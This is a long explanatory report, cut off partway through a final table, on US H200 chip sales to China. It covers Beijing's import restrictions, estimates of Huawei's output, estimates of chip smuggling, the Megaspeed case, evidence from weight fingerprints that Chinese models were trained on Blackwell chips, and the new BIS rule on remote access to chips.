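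Orders for the H200 suggest that money was not the main limit on how much computing power Chinese companies could add. They ordered more than two million of the chips in December 2025, which would have cost about $54 billion at Nvidia's price of $27,000 each. Some buyers may have ordered more than they needed because they expected Nvidia to ration supplies. Even half that sum would be a large commitment, so the companies probably had a use for more compute.

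Electricity is less of an obstacle in China than in the United States. 880,000 H200s would draw about 1.1 gigawatts before cooling, based on the server power figures that the Institute for Progress used. China could probably supply that easily, since it generates more electricity than the United States. Cheap power also helps it use weaker chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of electricity for its equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 for an H200 in its server.

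American companies can buy the chips but may have to wait for the power to run them. To the extent that chips sit idle in the United States, ratios based on chip production overstate the American advantage in computing power in use.

DeepSeek provides much of the evidence that a developer can do well with fewer chips. After it released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. R1 was built on an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, V3's main training run needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B required, and ten thousand H200s could complete the run in about ten days.

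In his *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Gregory Allen of CSIS pointed out that the cost of that run, about $5 million, excluded the hundreds of experiments DeepSeek had run beforehand, the later fine-tuning and the cost of serving users. Many people had mistaken the $5 million figure for the cost of building such a model. DeepSeek's efficiency was real, but as Amodei argued, it does not remove the demand for chips.

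Scarcity has also led Chinese companies to get more out of the chips they have. For example, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, they process many users' requests together and use some chips to process prompts and others to generate answers. American companies also benefit from such methods, but the benefit is greatest where chips are scarcest.

More recently, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If the chips were as fast as the 910C and ran at 40% of full speed, they could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, more than three times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Chinese hardware could therefore plausibly support a large training run, although keeping so many chips working together at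 that speed would be difficult.

It's also hard to tell how few chips Chinese developers use. The Indian Express described a recent study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the study is right, some of the models that seemed to show how little compute was needed were trained on better hardware than outsiders assumed.

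### How far more chips could close the gap in models

Chinese models trail American ones by less than the difference in compute might suggest. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had been seven months behind on average since 2023. Anthropic put the gap in May at several months or more. According to *US vs China*, an anonymous online dashboard, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 shows a gap of only 2.7 percentage points between the best models of each country on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Ordinary users' preferences can miss differences on difficult work such as long programming tasks, so a small gap on Arena is compatible with a lag of several months.

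If training costs fall fourfold each year, as Dario Amodei guesses, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute should be about 17 months behind, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of the actual lag. One reason for the smaller gap, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that China can give a few important projects enough chips to compete, even though its total is small. The shortage still limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once, and how many people can use them.

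The same rule gives a rough estimate of the sales' possible effect. Adding 880,000 H200s to China's stock of two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would bring China forward by about three months. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would bring it forward by a little over two months, and 90,000 by about 12 days. The rule overstates the present lag, so it probably overstates these gains too.

A single company could gain much more than the national average. If a Chinese developer with the equivalent of 50,000 H100s received 150,000 H200s, the number BIS approved for Tencent, its compute would quadruple. By Amodei's rule, that would move the developer forward by a year. If it received only 10,000 H200s, about what several large companies had obtained by autumn 2026, it would move forward by about six or seven weeks.

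## Whether American chips keep China dependent or only fill a gap

Washington approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s to China, but few reached Chinese developers, mainly because Beijing kept most of them out. Americans who favoured the sales had expected Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's chips, spend less on Huawei's and keep writing software for American hardware. Opponents had expected Beijing to protect its chipmakers whatever Washington did, and to import American chips only until Chinese factories could replace them.

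The two sides disagree about what a Chinese company would do if it couldn't buy the H200. If it would buy Huawei chips instead, selling it the H200 takes a customer from Huawei and adds little to China's computing power. If it would go without, Huawei loses nothing and China gains all of the chip's computing power.

### Beijing's restrictions from July 2025

On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor security risks" in the chip. In a statement published in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking features. It also claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.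 The American debate about location checks had given Beijing a public reason to distrust the chips. Nvidia replied that its products had no backdoors, according to Qian's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (2025).

Chinese officials also sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In the following months, Beijing barred state-funded data centres and technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, Reuters reported in Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. China's share of its revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 7.6% in the first nine months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's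 *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025).

After Trump approved the H200 in December, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they would want. The officials also considered making companies buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). David Sacks, who had hoped that older American chips would take business from Huawei, said on 12 December that China was rejecting the H200 because "they want semiconductor independence", Advisor Perspectives reported. He was relying on a news report, and Beijing had not yet publicly accepted or refused the chip.

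A month later, Beijing acted much as he had described. BIS posted its new licensing rule on 13 January 2026 (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). That day, Chinese officials told technology companies not to buy H200s unless necessary, and that week customs officers told shipping agents that the chips could not enter the country. One person familiar with the instructions called them "basically a ban for now" (TradingPedia, *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions*, 2026). Within days, makers of the H200's circuit boards and other parts paused production (Report.az, *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments*, 2026).

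Beijing then partly relaxed the ban. In early 2026 it authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, but the companies did not immediately place orders. American licences were still restrictive, and the State Department was pressing for tighter terms. By July the reported total was below 200,000, for training only, and Chinese officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference, CNA reported. In the autumn Chinese officials were still blocking large-scale imports.

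### Official and reported reasons

Beijing's only detailed public reason was security, which it gave for the H20. On the H200, its foreign ministry at first said only that China valued cooperation with the United States. In January, Reuters's sources on the new restrictions did not know whether officials wanted to keep the chip out, help Chinese chipmakers or gain leverage in talks with Washington.

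The state and party press explained the reasons for caution more openly. The Emerging Technology Observatory found four objections in that press and related commentary: Washington could cut off the supply again, imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers, foreign chips might be insecure, and CUDA would tie developers to Nvidia. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the distrust that erratic American policy had caused.

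Howard Lutnick made the American strategy clear to Chinese officials in July 2025, when he spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted". The same month, *People's Daily* published an interview warning that Nvidia used CUDA to lock in its customers.

Other Chinese commentators wanted the chips. Asia Times quoted a columnist writing as Tangyipao, who argued that H200s would let Chinese laboratories build systems close to the best American ones. He defended a "two-track" approach of using imported chips alongside domestic ones.

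Beijing's rules for the H200 look more like an attempt to protect Chinese chipmakers than a response to fears of backdoors. If officials had thought Nvidia could shut the chips down or spy through them, they would have had little reason to let Alibaba train its most valuable models on them. Security concerns may still explain the stricter guidance for government work. The rules may also be a bargaining tool, but that is harder to check because officials have not said what they would want in return for admitting the chips.

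### How many chips Huawei makes

Published figures for Huawei's 2025 chip output differ more than fourfold. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, fewer than it could sell, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He also warned against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The market research firm TrendForce noted that the Wall Street Journal had reported Huawei was preparing to deliver more than 800,000 chips.

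Part of the difference may come from whether people count chips or dies. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and Huawei's 910C contains two. MEXC's *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes internal plans to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, twice the 2025 number. Those chips would use 1.2 million of the 1.6 million dies that Huawei hoped to have that year, some of which were already in stock.

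Huawei also aimed to make about 750,000 of its newer 950PR chips in 2026, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Feith cited the Institute for Progress, which expressed Huawei's likely 2026 output as an equivalent number of Nvidia B300s.

| Year | Number | What it counts | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 200,000 at most | Ascend chips | Official US estimate |
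| 2025 | over 800,000 | Ascend 910B and 910C chips | Company plan, according to the press |
| 2025 | about 300,000 | 910C chips | Implied by the company's plan for 2026 |
| 2026 | 600,000 | 910C chips | Company plan, according to the press |
| 2026 | 750,000 | 950PR chips | Company target, according to the press |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | All Huawei AI chips | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 2026 | 62,000 to 160,000 | Huawei's output in B300-equivalents | Institute for Progress' estimate |

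Huawei's two targets for 2026 add up to 1.35 million chips, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million, although Huawei may have moved factory capacity from one chip to the other. The Institute for Progress' range equals roughly 140,000 to 550,000 H100s, depending on how one compares the chips, which is well below the 880,000 in Epoch AI's estimate. Both estimates are small compared with Nvidia's output.

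These figures leave out other Chinese suppliers. Cambricon has gained customers because of Huawei's shortages, and Alibaba introduced its own chip, the Zhenwu 810E, in early 2026. TrendForce estimated in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers might reach a 40% share of their home market.

### Yield, machines and memory

Huawei designs its chips, and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures them. SMIC lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print its finest circuits, so it has to print some layers in several passes on older machines. Each pass takes time and can add defects. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes SMIC's difficulty in moving beyond this generation of manufacturing to American and allied controls on equipment.

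Yield is the share of dies that work. If fatal defects fall at random on the silicon, a simple formula is:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × area of the die)

If a factory leaves 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, about 30% of its six-square-centimetre dies would work, compared with about 55% of dies half that size. The smaller dies would give it nearly twice as much usable silicon from the same wafer, the disc on which factories make chips. Huawei can therefore get more working chips by making each die smaller and less powerful, or by joining small dies together, though joining them creates its own manufacturing problems. The defect rate here is only an illustration, but the result for the larger die would fit Brian Mast's claim that about 30 in 100 advanced Chinese chips work.

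SMIC planned to increase its most advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, Tom's Hardware reported. To do that, it needs buildings, machines and people who can maintain the machines. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chip-making tools, according to The Business Times.

Even good dies are of little use without fast memory. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the main limit on Huawei's production for now. Huawei supplements Chinese-made memory with foreign stockpiles, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. Without these, it could make only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease as Chinese memory production grows towards 2030.

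### Whose sales the H200 would replace

In 2026, Huawei could already sell more chips than it made. It expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors, 60% more than in 2025, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. At its September conference, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It also raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components, Inc. Russia reported.

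While Huawei sells everything it makes, imports take no sales from it until they have filled the shortage:

Huawei's lost sales = imports + Huawei's output − Chinese demand

American chips take no sales from Huawei if Chinese demand exceeds what both can supply. The chips BIS had approved by May are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, and so is Huawei's estimated 2026 output, for a total of 1.76 million. Even if the two million H200s that Chinese companies had ordered by December 2025 were all they wanted from any supplier, demand would exceed that total. If Beijing had let in every approved chip, the chips would probably have added to China's computing power without leaving Huawei with unsold stock.

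Buyers may have exaggerated their orders, but imports could still have cost Huawei money. A company with a ready supply of H200s would be less willing to pay 60% more for a Huawei chip. If competition had kept the prices of all Huawei's chips 20% lower, Huawei would have lost about $2.4 billion of its expected 2026 revenue, which it could have spent on research or new factories.

Once Huawei can make more chips than its customers want, each Nvidia sale is more likely to replace a Huawei sale, as Sacks hoped. But by then Beijing will need American chips less and have more reason to keep them out.

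### How software ties a developer to a chip

The work of moving a model from CUDA to CANN, Huawei's platform, varies widely. Engineers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which passes each calculation to a routine for the chip in use. If CANN already has a fast routine for every calculation, engineers can move the model with modest changes and a lot of testing.

Moving pays when the saving exceeds the cost:

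saving per chip × number of chips > one-off cost of conversion

Suppose converting software to run on non-Nvidia chips costs $50 million. To recover that, a company with 1,000 chips would need to save $50,000 on each, which is more than an H200 costs, while a company with 100,000 would need to save only $500. Large companies therefore have more reason to switch. Once one of them has converted a popular open model, others can reuse much of the work. A shortage of Nvidia chips has the same effect as a very high price, because a company may convert its software just to get chips.

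Inference is easier than training to move from Nvidia chips to Huawei chips. A company that serves a finished model can compare the model's outputs on both and switch one server at a time. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results for weeks, and small numerical errors can accumulate until they spoil the run.

DeepSeek weakened Nvidia's hold on inference with V4, a model it released in April 2026. It gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to adapt the model to Huawei's Ascend chips and CANN software. All of Huawei's large Ascend systems could run V4 on release day, and Alibaba and Tencent offered it on their cloud services within hours, according to Tom's Hardware. V4 still works with CUDA, so developers gained an alternative to Nvidia without having to leave it. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil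 China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

Chinese developers have found Nvidia's chips harder to replace for training than for inference. Inc. Russia reported that DeepSeek and other leading developers still trained mainly on Nvidia chips in September 2026 and used Chinese chips mostly for inference. Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips suggests that this could change.

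DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, which Huawei designed for training, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Their combined total processing performance (TPP) equals that of about 81,000 H100s. At 40% of full speed, they could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a little over half the estimated number used to train Grok 4. If DeepSeek trains a leading model there, developers will have much stronger evidence that they can do without CUDA. Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the 960, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year.

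Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, claimed in September that Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei's expected revenue averages $3 billion a quarter, somewhat more than the $2.4 billion Nvidia received for licensed chips in the quarter to October. But the RTX graphics cards that Chinese companies had ordered from Nvidia have a combined list price nearly three times Huawei's expected revenue for the year. Those cards also run CUDA, Nvidia's software, so developers can keep using it even if Beijing lets in few H200s.

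### Whether the controls built up Huawei

After Trump approved H200 sales to China, Nvidia said that "three years of overbroad export controls fueled America's foreign competitors". Chinese experts similarly said in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. Both sources had reasons to oppose the controls, since Nvidia wanted to sell more chips and Global Times belongs to the Chinese state, which would like Washington to lift them.

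The controls probably sent customers to Huawei, but it is hard to tell how much Chinese investment they caused. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors part of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. Washington began restricting Huawei's access to American technology in 2019 and imposed broad AI chip controls in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later, and demand for AI chips rose around the world. Chinese companies would have increased their investment in these chips even without the controls. Because Washington also restricted chipmaking machines and memory, the additional spending could produce less progress than it otherwise would have.

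The loosening of controls in 2025 might have tested whether American sales keep China dependent, but Beijing was considering up to $70 billion in support for its chipmakers the same week Trump approved the H200. Chinese planners may have decided after the H20 halt in April 2025 that they could not rely on American supply. If so, allowing sales again would not undo the halt's effect.

### What Beijing's refusal does to both predictions

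Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips in late 2026. According to CNA, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than $900,000 by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reported that a Reuters review had found more than $3.2 billion in Chinese projects tied to restricted Nvidia chips, including some by universities, state-owned engineering groups and ventures with local government backing. That total includes plans as well as completed installations, so it is better evidence of demand than of how many chips arrived.

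Lutnick was largely right about what Chinese developers would want, but Beijing decided what they could import. A company weighs the cost of converting its software against the price of the chips, but its government can make it bear that cost for the sake of national independence. Chinese dependence on Nvidia gives Washington little leverage if Beijing is willing to cut off the supply itself.

Beijing's refusal also undercuts Jensen Huang's warning that American restrictions would give Huawei a protected home market, because Beijing was already protecting that market while American sales were legal. An American ban would have added little protection in 2026, though it would have removed any chance of Beijing relenting later.

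The refusal also meant that the sales added much less computing power than opponents had feared when they estimated the effect of selling millions of H200s. But Beijing could still admit the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong at any time.

The H200s that Beijing did let in are likely to help China more than an average chip would. Officials wanted companies to use them for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and to favour Chinese chips for inference, where American and Chinese chips compete most directly. Each H200 therefore helps a Chinese developer while taking little business from Huawei, much as the hawks predicted, though so far on a small scale.

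Even if Beijing now admitted all 600,000 chips, Huawei could probably still sell everything it made, so the imports would show only that China was short of chips. A better test of Lutnick's theory will come when Huawei has chips to spare. If Chinese companies still pay more for Nvidia's chips then, and Beijing lets them, the software will have kept them dependent, as Lutnick hoped.

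## Whether limits on sales can be enforced

Chinese companies that could not import the H200 could still look for smuggled chips or rent chips abroad. If either is easy, a ban costs Nvidia revenue and does little to slow China. Jensen Huang took roughly this view in December 2025, when he said that restrictions had not slowed Chinese progress in AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

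If Washington can enforce a ban, defenders of controlled sales can no longer argue that China would get the chips anyway. But poor enforcement weakens the case for controlled sales as well as the case for a ban. The January 2026 rule is supposed to keep licensed H200s away from the Chinese military and unauthorised renters, and BIS would have to check this inside China.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

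On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that computers containing Nvidia chips had reached China through smuggling. The Korea Times quoted him as saying it happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed export law and had never knowingly diverted chips. A year earlier the company had said it did not see widespread smuggling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*. Huang's testimony establishes that some smuggling happens, but it does not show how much.

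In March 2026 federal agents arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Within a week agents arrested three more people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. The Super Micro indictment states explicitly that $510 million worth of servers reached China, all in April and May 2025, but other passages suggest that prosecutors think most of the $2.5 billion worth did.

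Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists 12 publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. The cases involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, account for nearly 90% of this computing power. Epoch AI cites a plea deal in only one of the 12 cases, which involved 1,776 H100s.

To get from the alleged cases to a total, Epoch AI had to guess how many of the chips reached China and how much smuggling nobody has discovered. In simplified form:

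smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents reached China and investigators have detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total smuggled is about 560,000. It would be 1.4 million if they have detected 10%, and about 180,000 if they have detected 80%. Epoch AI considered detection rates across this range and took 25% as its central value, partly because of research on how often the authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

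Epoch AI made a second estimate from the Chinese side of the trade by multiplying the number of sellers journalists had found by the amount each seemed to sell. It then combined the two estimates.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
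| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

Trade statistics provide a separate check for smuggling. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling these chips is legal in China, so importers there have less reason to hide them. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' trade records can also differ for other reasons, and Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling. The same month, C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation, concluded that restricted Nvidia chips were still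 reaching China and that universities were among the buyers.

Export controls considerably reduce China's supply of AI chips, even with large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China in 2025 alone. That is more than half of what BIS later approved for legal sale, but less than a quarter of the two million H200s that Chinese companies ordered once they thought they could buy them openly. Smuggled chips may also cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, in which case a given budget buys only half to two thirds as many.

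Legal sales might reduce smuggling by taking customers from smugglers. More than $1 billion of AI chips were reportedly smuggled into China between April and July 2025, while Washington was blocking sales of Nvidia's H20. Epoch AI thinks black-market demand fell when the administration dropped its block, but does not know whether demand recovered after Beijing blocked the H20. However, black-market buyers between April and July most wanted Nvidia's B200, so legal sales of an older chip would replace only some of that trade.

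### Megaspeed

Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents, and no court has found that it diverted any. The suspicion comes largely from a discrepancy between two chip counts. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 could have been in storage or in China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

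US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Huang told senators that Nvidia's staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found no evidence of the alleged diversion, though some equipment was still in boxes. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, stopped sales after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the staff inspect some of the boxes.

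Five months after that decision, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying. He replied that his statements had been truthful and that he had learned of the no-sell decision "sometime later" but could not recall when, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He also could not say when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department that it had stopped selling. His statement to Bloomberg could be literally true and still mislead, since inspectors who cannot open every box may miss diversion that has occurred.

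Nvidia's list applied only to its own sales. The government's Entity List restricts every supplier of goods under US export controls, but the Commerce Department added Megaspeed only on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision. Ten days before the listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Megaspeed was still not on the list. After the listing, Republican Senator Pete Ricketts said the department still had to explain "why this took so long", according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

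The listing is a trade measure and does not prove a crime. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reported that Megaspeed says it obeys US export law, and that it has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and count its chips. One of the six other companies listed that day was Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that had lent money to a Megaspeed company. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. The US and Singaporean investigations were continuing when the department acted.

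Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that listing Megaspeed would have almost no effect, because the Commerce Department had not extended the listing to foreign-made goods and TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replied that a separate rule already puts advanced AI chips under US control wherever they are made. The listing therefore matters for those chips, because BIS will now presume that it should refuse Megaspeed a licence. McGuire's objection seems more convincing for less powerful chips that the separate rule does not cover.

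### Blackwell patterns in Chinese models

On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published evidence that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Mahadik (2026) explained in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that the group studied the published weights of the developers' models and found patterns matching Blackwell in six of them, all released since April.

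The method depends on how developers start training a model. Software fills the model with random-looking numbers calculated from a single value called a seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers, but their arrangement depends on the chip. A chip divides the job among many threads, or small streams of calculation, and the number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has. The H100 and H200 have 132 cores, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

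At 2,048 threads per core, an H100 runs 270,336 threads and a B200 runs 303,104. In a simplified version of the process, each thread writes one number into a long list, and then all of them move on to the next stretch. On a B200, the first thread writes its second number in position 303,105. On an H100, a different thread fills that position because the second stretch starts earlier.

Training changes most of these numbers but leaves a few almost untouched, such as those for words and symbols that never appeared in the training text. The researchers searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers. They then repeated the process on real chips, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of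 numbers they had selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Another 16 rows matched closely, and training had partly altered the remaining eight. An H100 reproduced none. For DeepSeek's older V3 model, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving numbers and the B300 failed.

The group also tested its method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026). This is strong evidence that Blackwell chips produced the starting numbers. The only alternative the researchers identified was a specially configured AMD chip, which is also barred from export to China. They ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thought it very unlikely for the other five models.

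Blackwell chips may also have done the training, but this is less certain. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the researchers as writing that their result "supports, without proving" that inference. A developer could create the starting numbers on one machine and train the model on others, though it has no obvious reason to. The researchers estimated that the five largest training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, but they assumed that the same kind of chip did all the work and said they were not confident in the number.

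As of mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026). DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed the results, but he did not name them. The group that ran the tests found only Hopper patterns in the latest models it examined from Alibaba, Tencent and three other companies. The H100, H800 and H200 all leave the same pattern, so the method cannot distinguish a licensed H200 from a smuggled H100.

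The study also cannot show where the chips were. A senior US official told Reuters early in 2026 that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reported that in July the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand. The pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits both parts of that accusation, since a smuggled GB300 and a rented one leave the same trace. *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'* (Alleyne, 2025) reported that Nvidia had used that term for an earlier report of smuggling by DeepSeek.

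Smuggling a Blackwell chip into China was illegal throughout, but renting one in Thailand appeared to be lawful until late November 2026. If the developers rented their chips, the study shows a gap in the rules rather than a failure to enforce them. In either case, Chinese developers used Blackwell chips despite the refusal to sell them.

### The remote-access rule

BIS tried to close the rental gap with an interim rule released on 16 November 2026, which also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H200s). Connected data centres that share their work count as one.

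The limit is low. Running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, 758 H200s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly four fifths of what DeepSeek needed for V3's main training run. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing power to serve a modest number of users or adjust an existing model.

The rule applies to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. The rule also covers access through intermediaries, so a data centre has to know something about its customers' customers. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to the National Law Review (2026).

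A company like Megaspeed could pass this ownership test, since BIS described its parent as another South-East Asian company. To address this, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because it considers diversion more likely there. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports identifying the products, quantities and companies involved. The exemption covers only the country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent Chinese customers more than 12 million TPP.

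The rental limit exempts chips that only run commercial recommendation systems, such as the software that picks which products a shopper sees. The data centre may not use these chips to generate new content. An H200 can do either job, so BIS will need to know what the chips are being used for as well as who is renting them.

Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate goods, software and technology. BIS previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules because the provider sends nothing to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over rentals but that Congress has not passed. The law firm WilmerHale took that support as a sign that BIS had thought it needed a new law.

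BIS presents the rule as a control on the use of exported hardware. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, even though the chips have not moved. This reasoning is easiest to defend for chips that have not yet shipped, because export licences commonly depend on how the buyer will use the goods. It is harder to defend for a data centre that lawfully imported its chips years ago and then signed a Chinese customer.

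Data centres already serving such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That threat may work even if a court would reject BIS's claim over the chips a data centre already has, because its owner will want new ones. BIS also asserted that some past rentals had needed a licence all along, including those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster called BIS's statements about past rentals "contestable".

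### What bans, customer checks and tracking can detect

Sales bans, customer checks and location tracking detect different things.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
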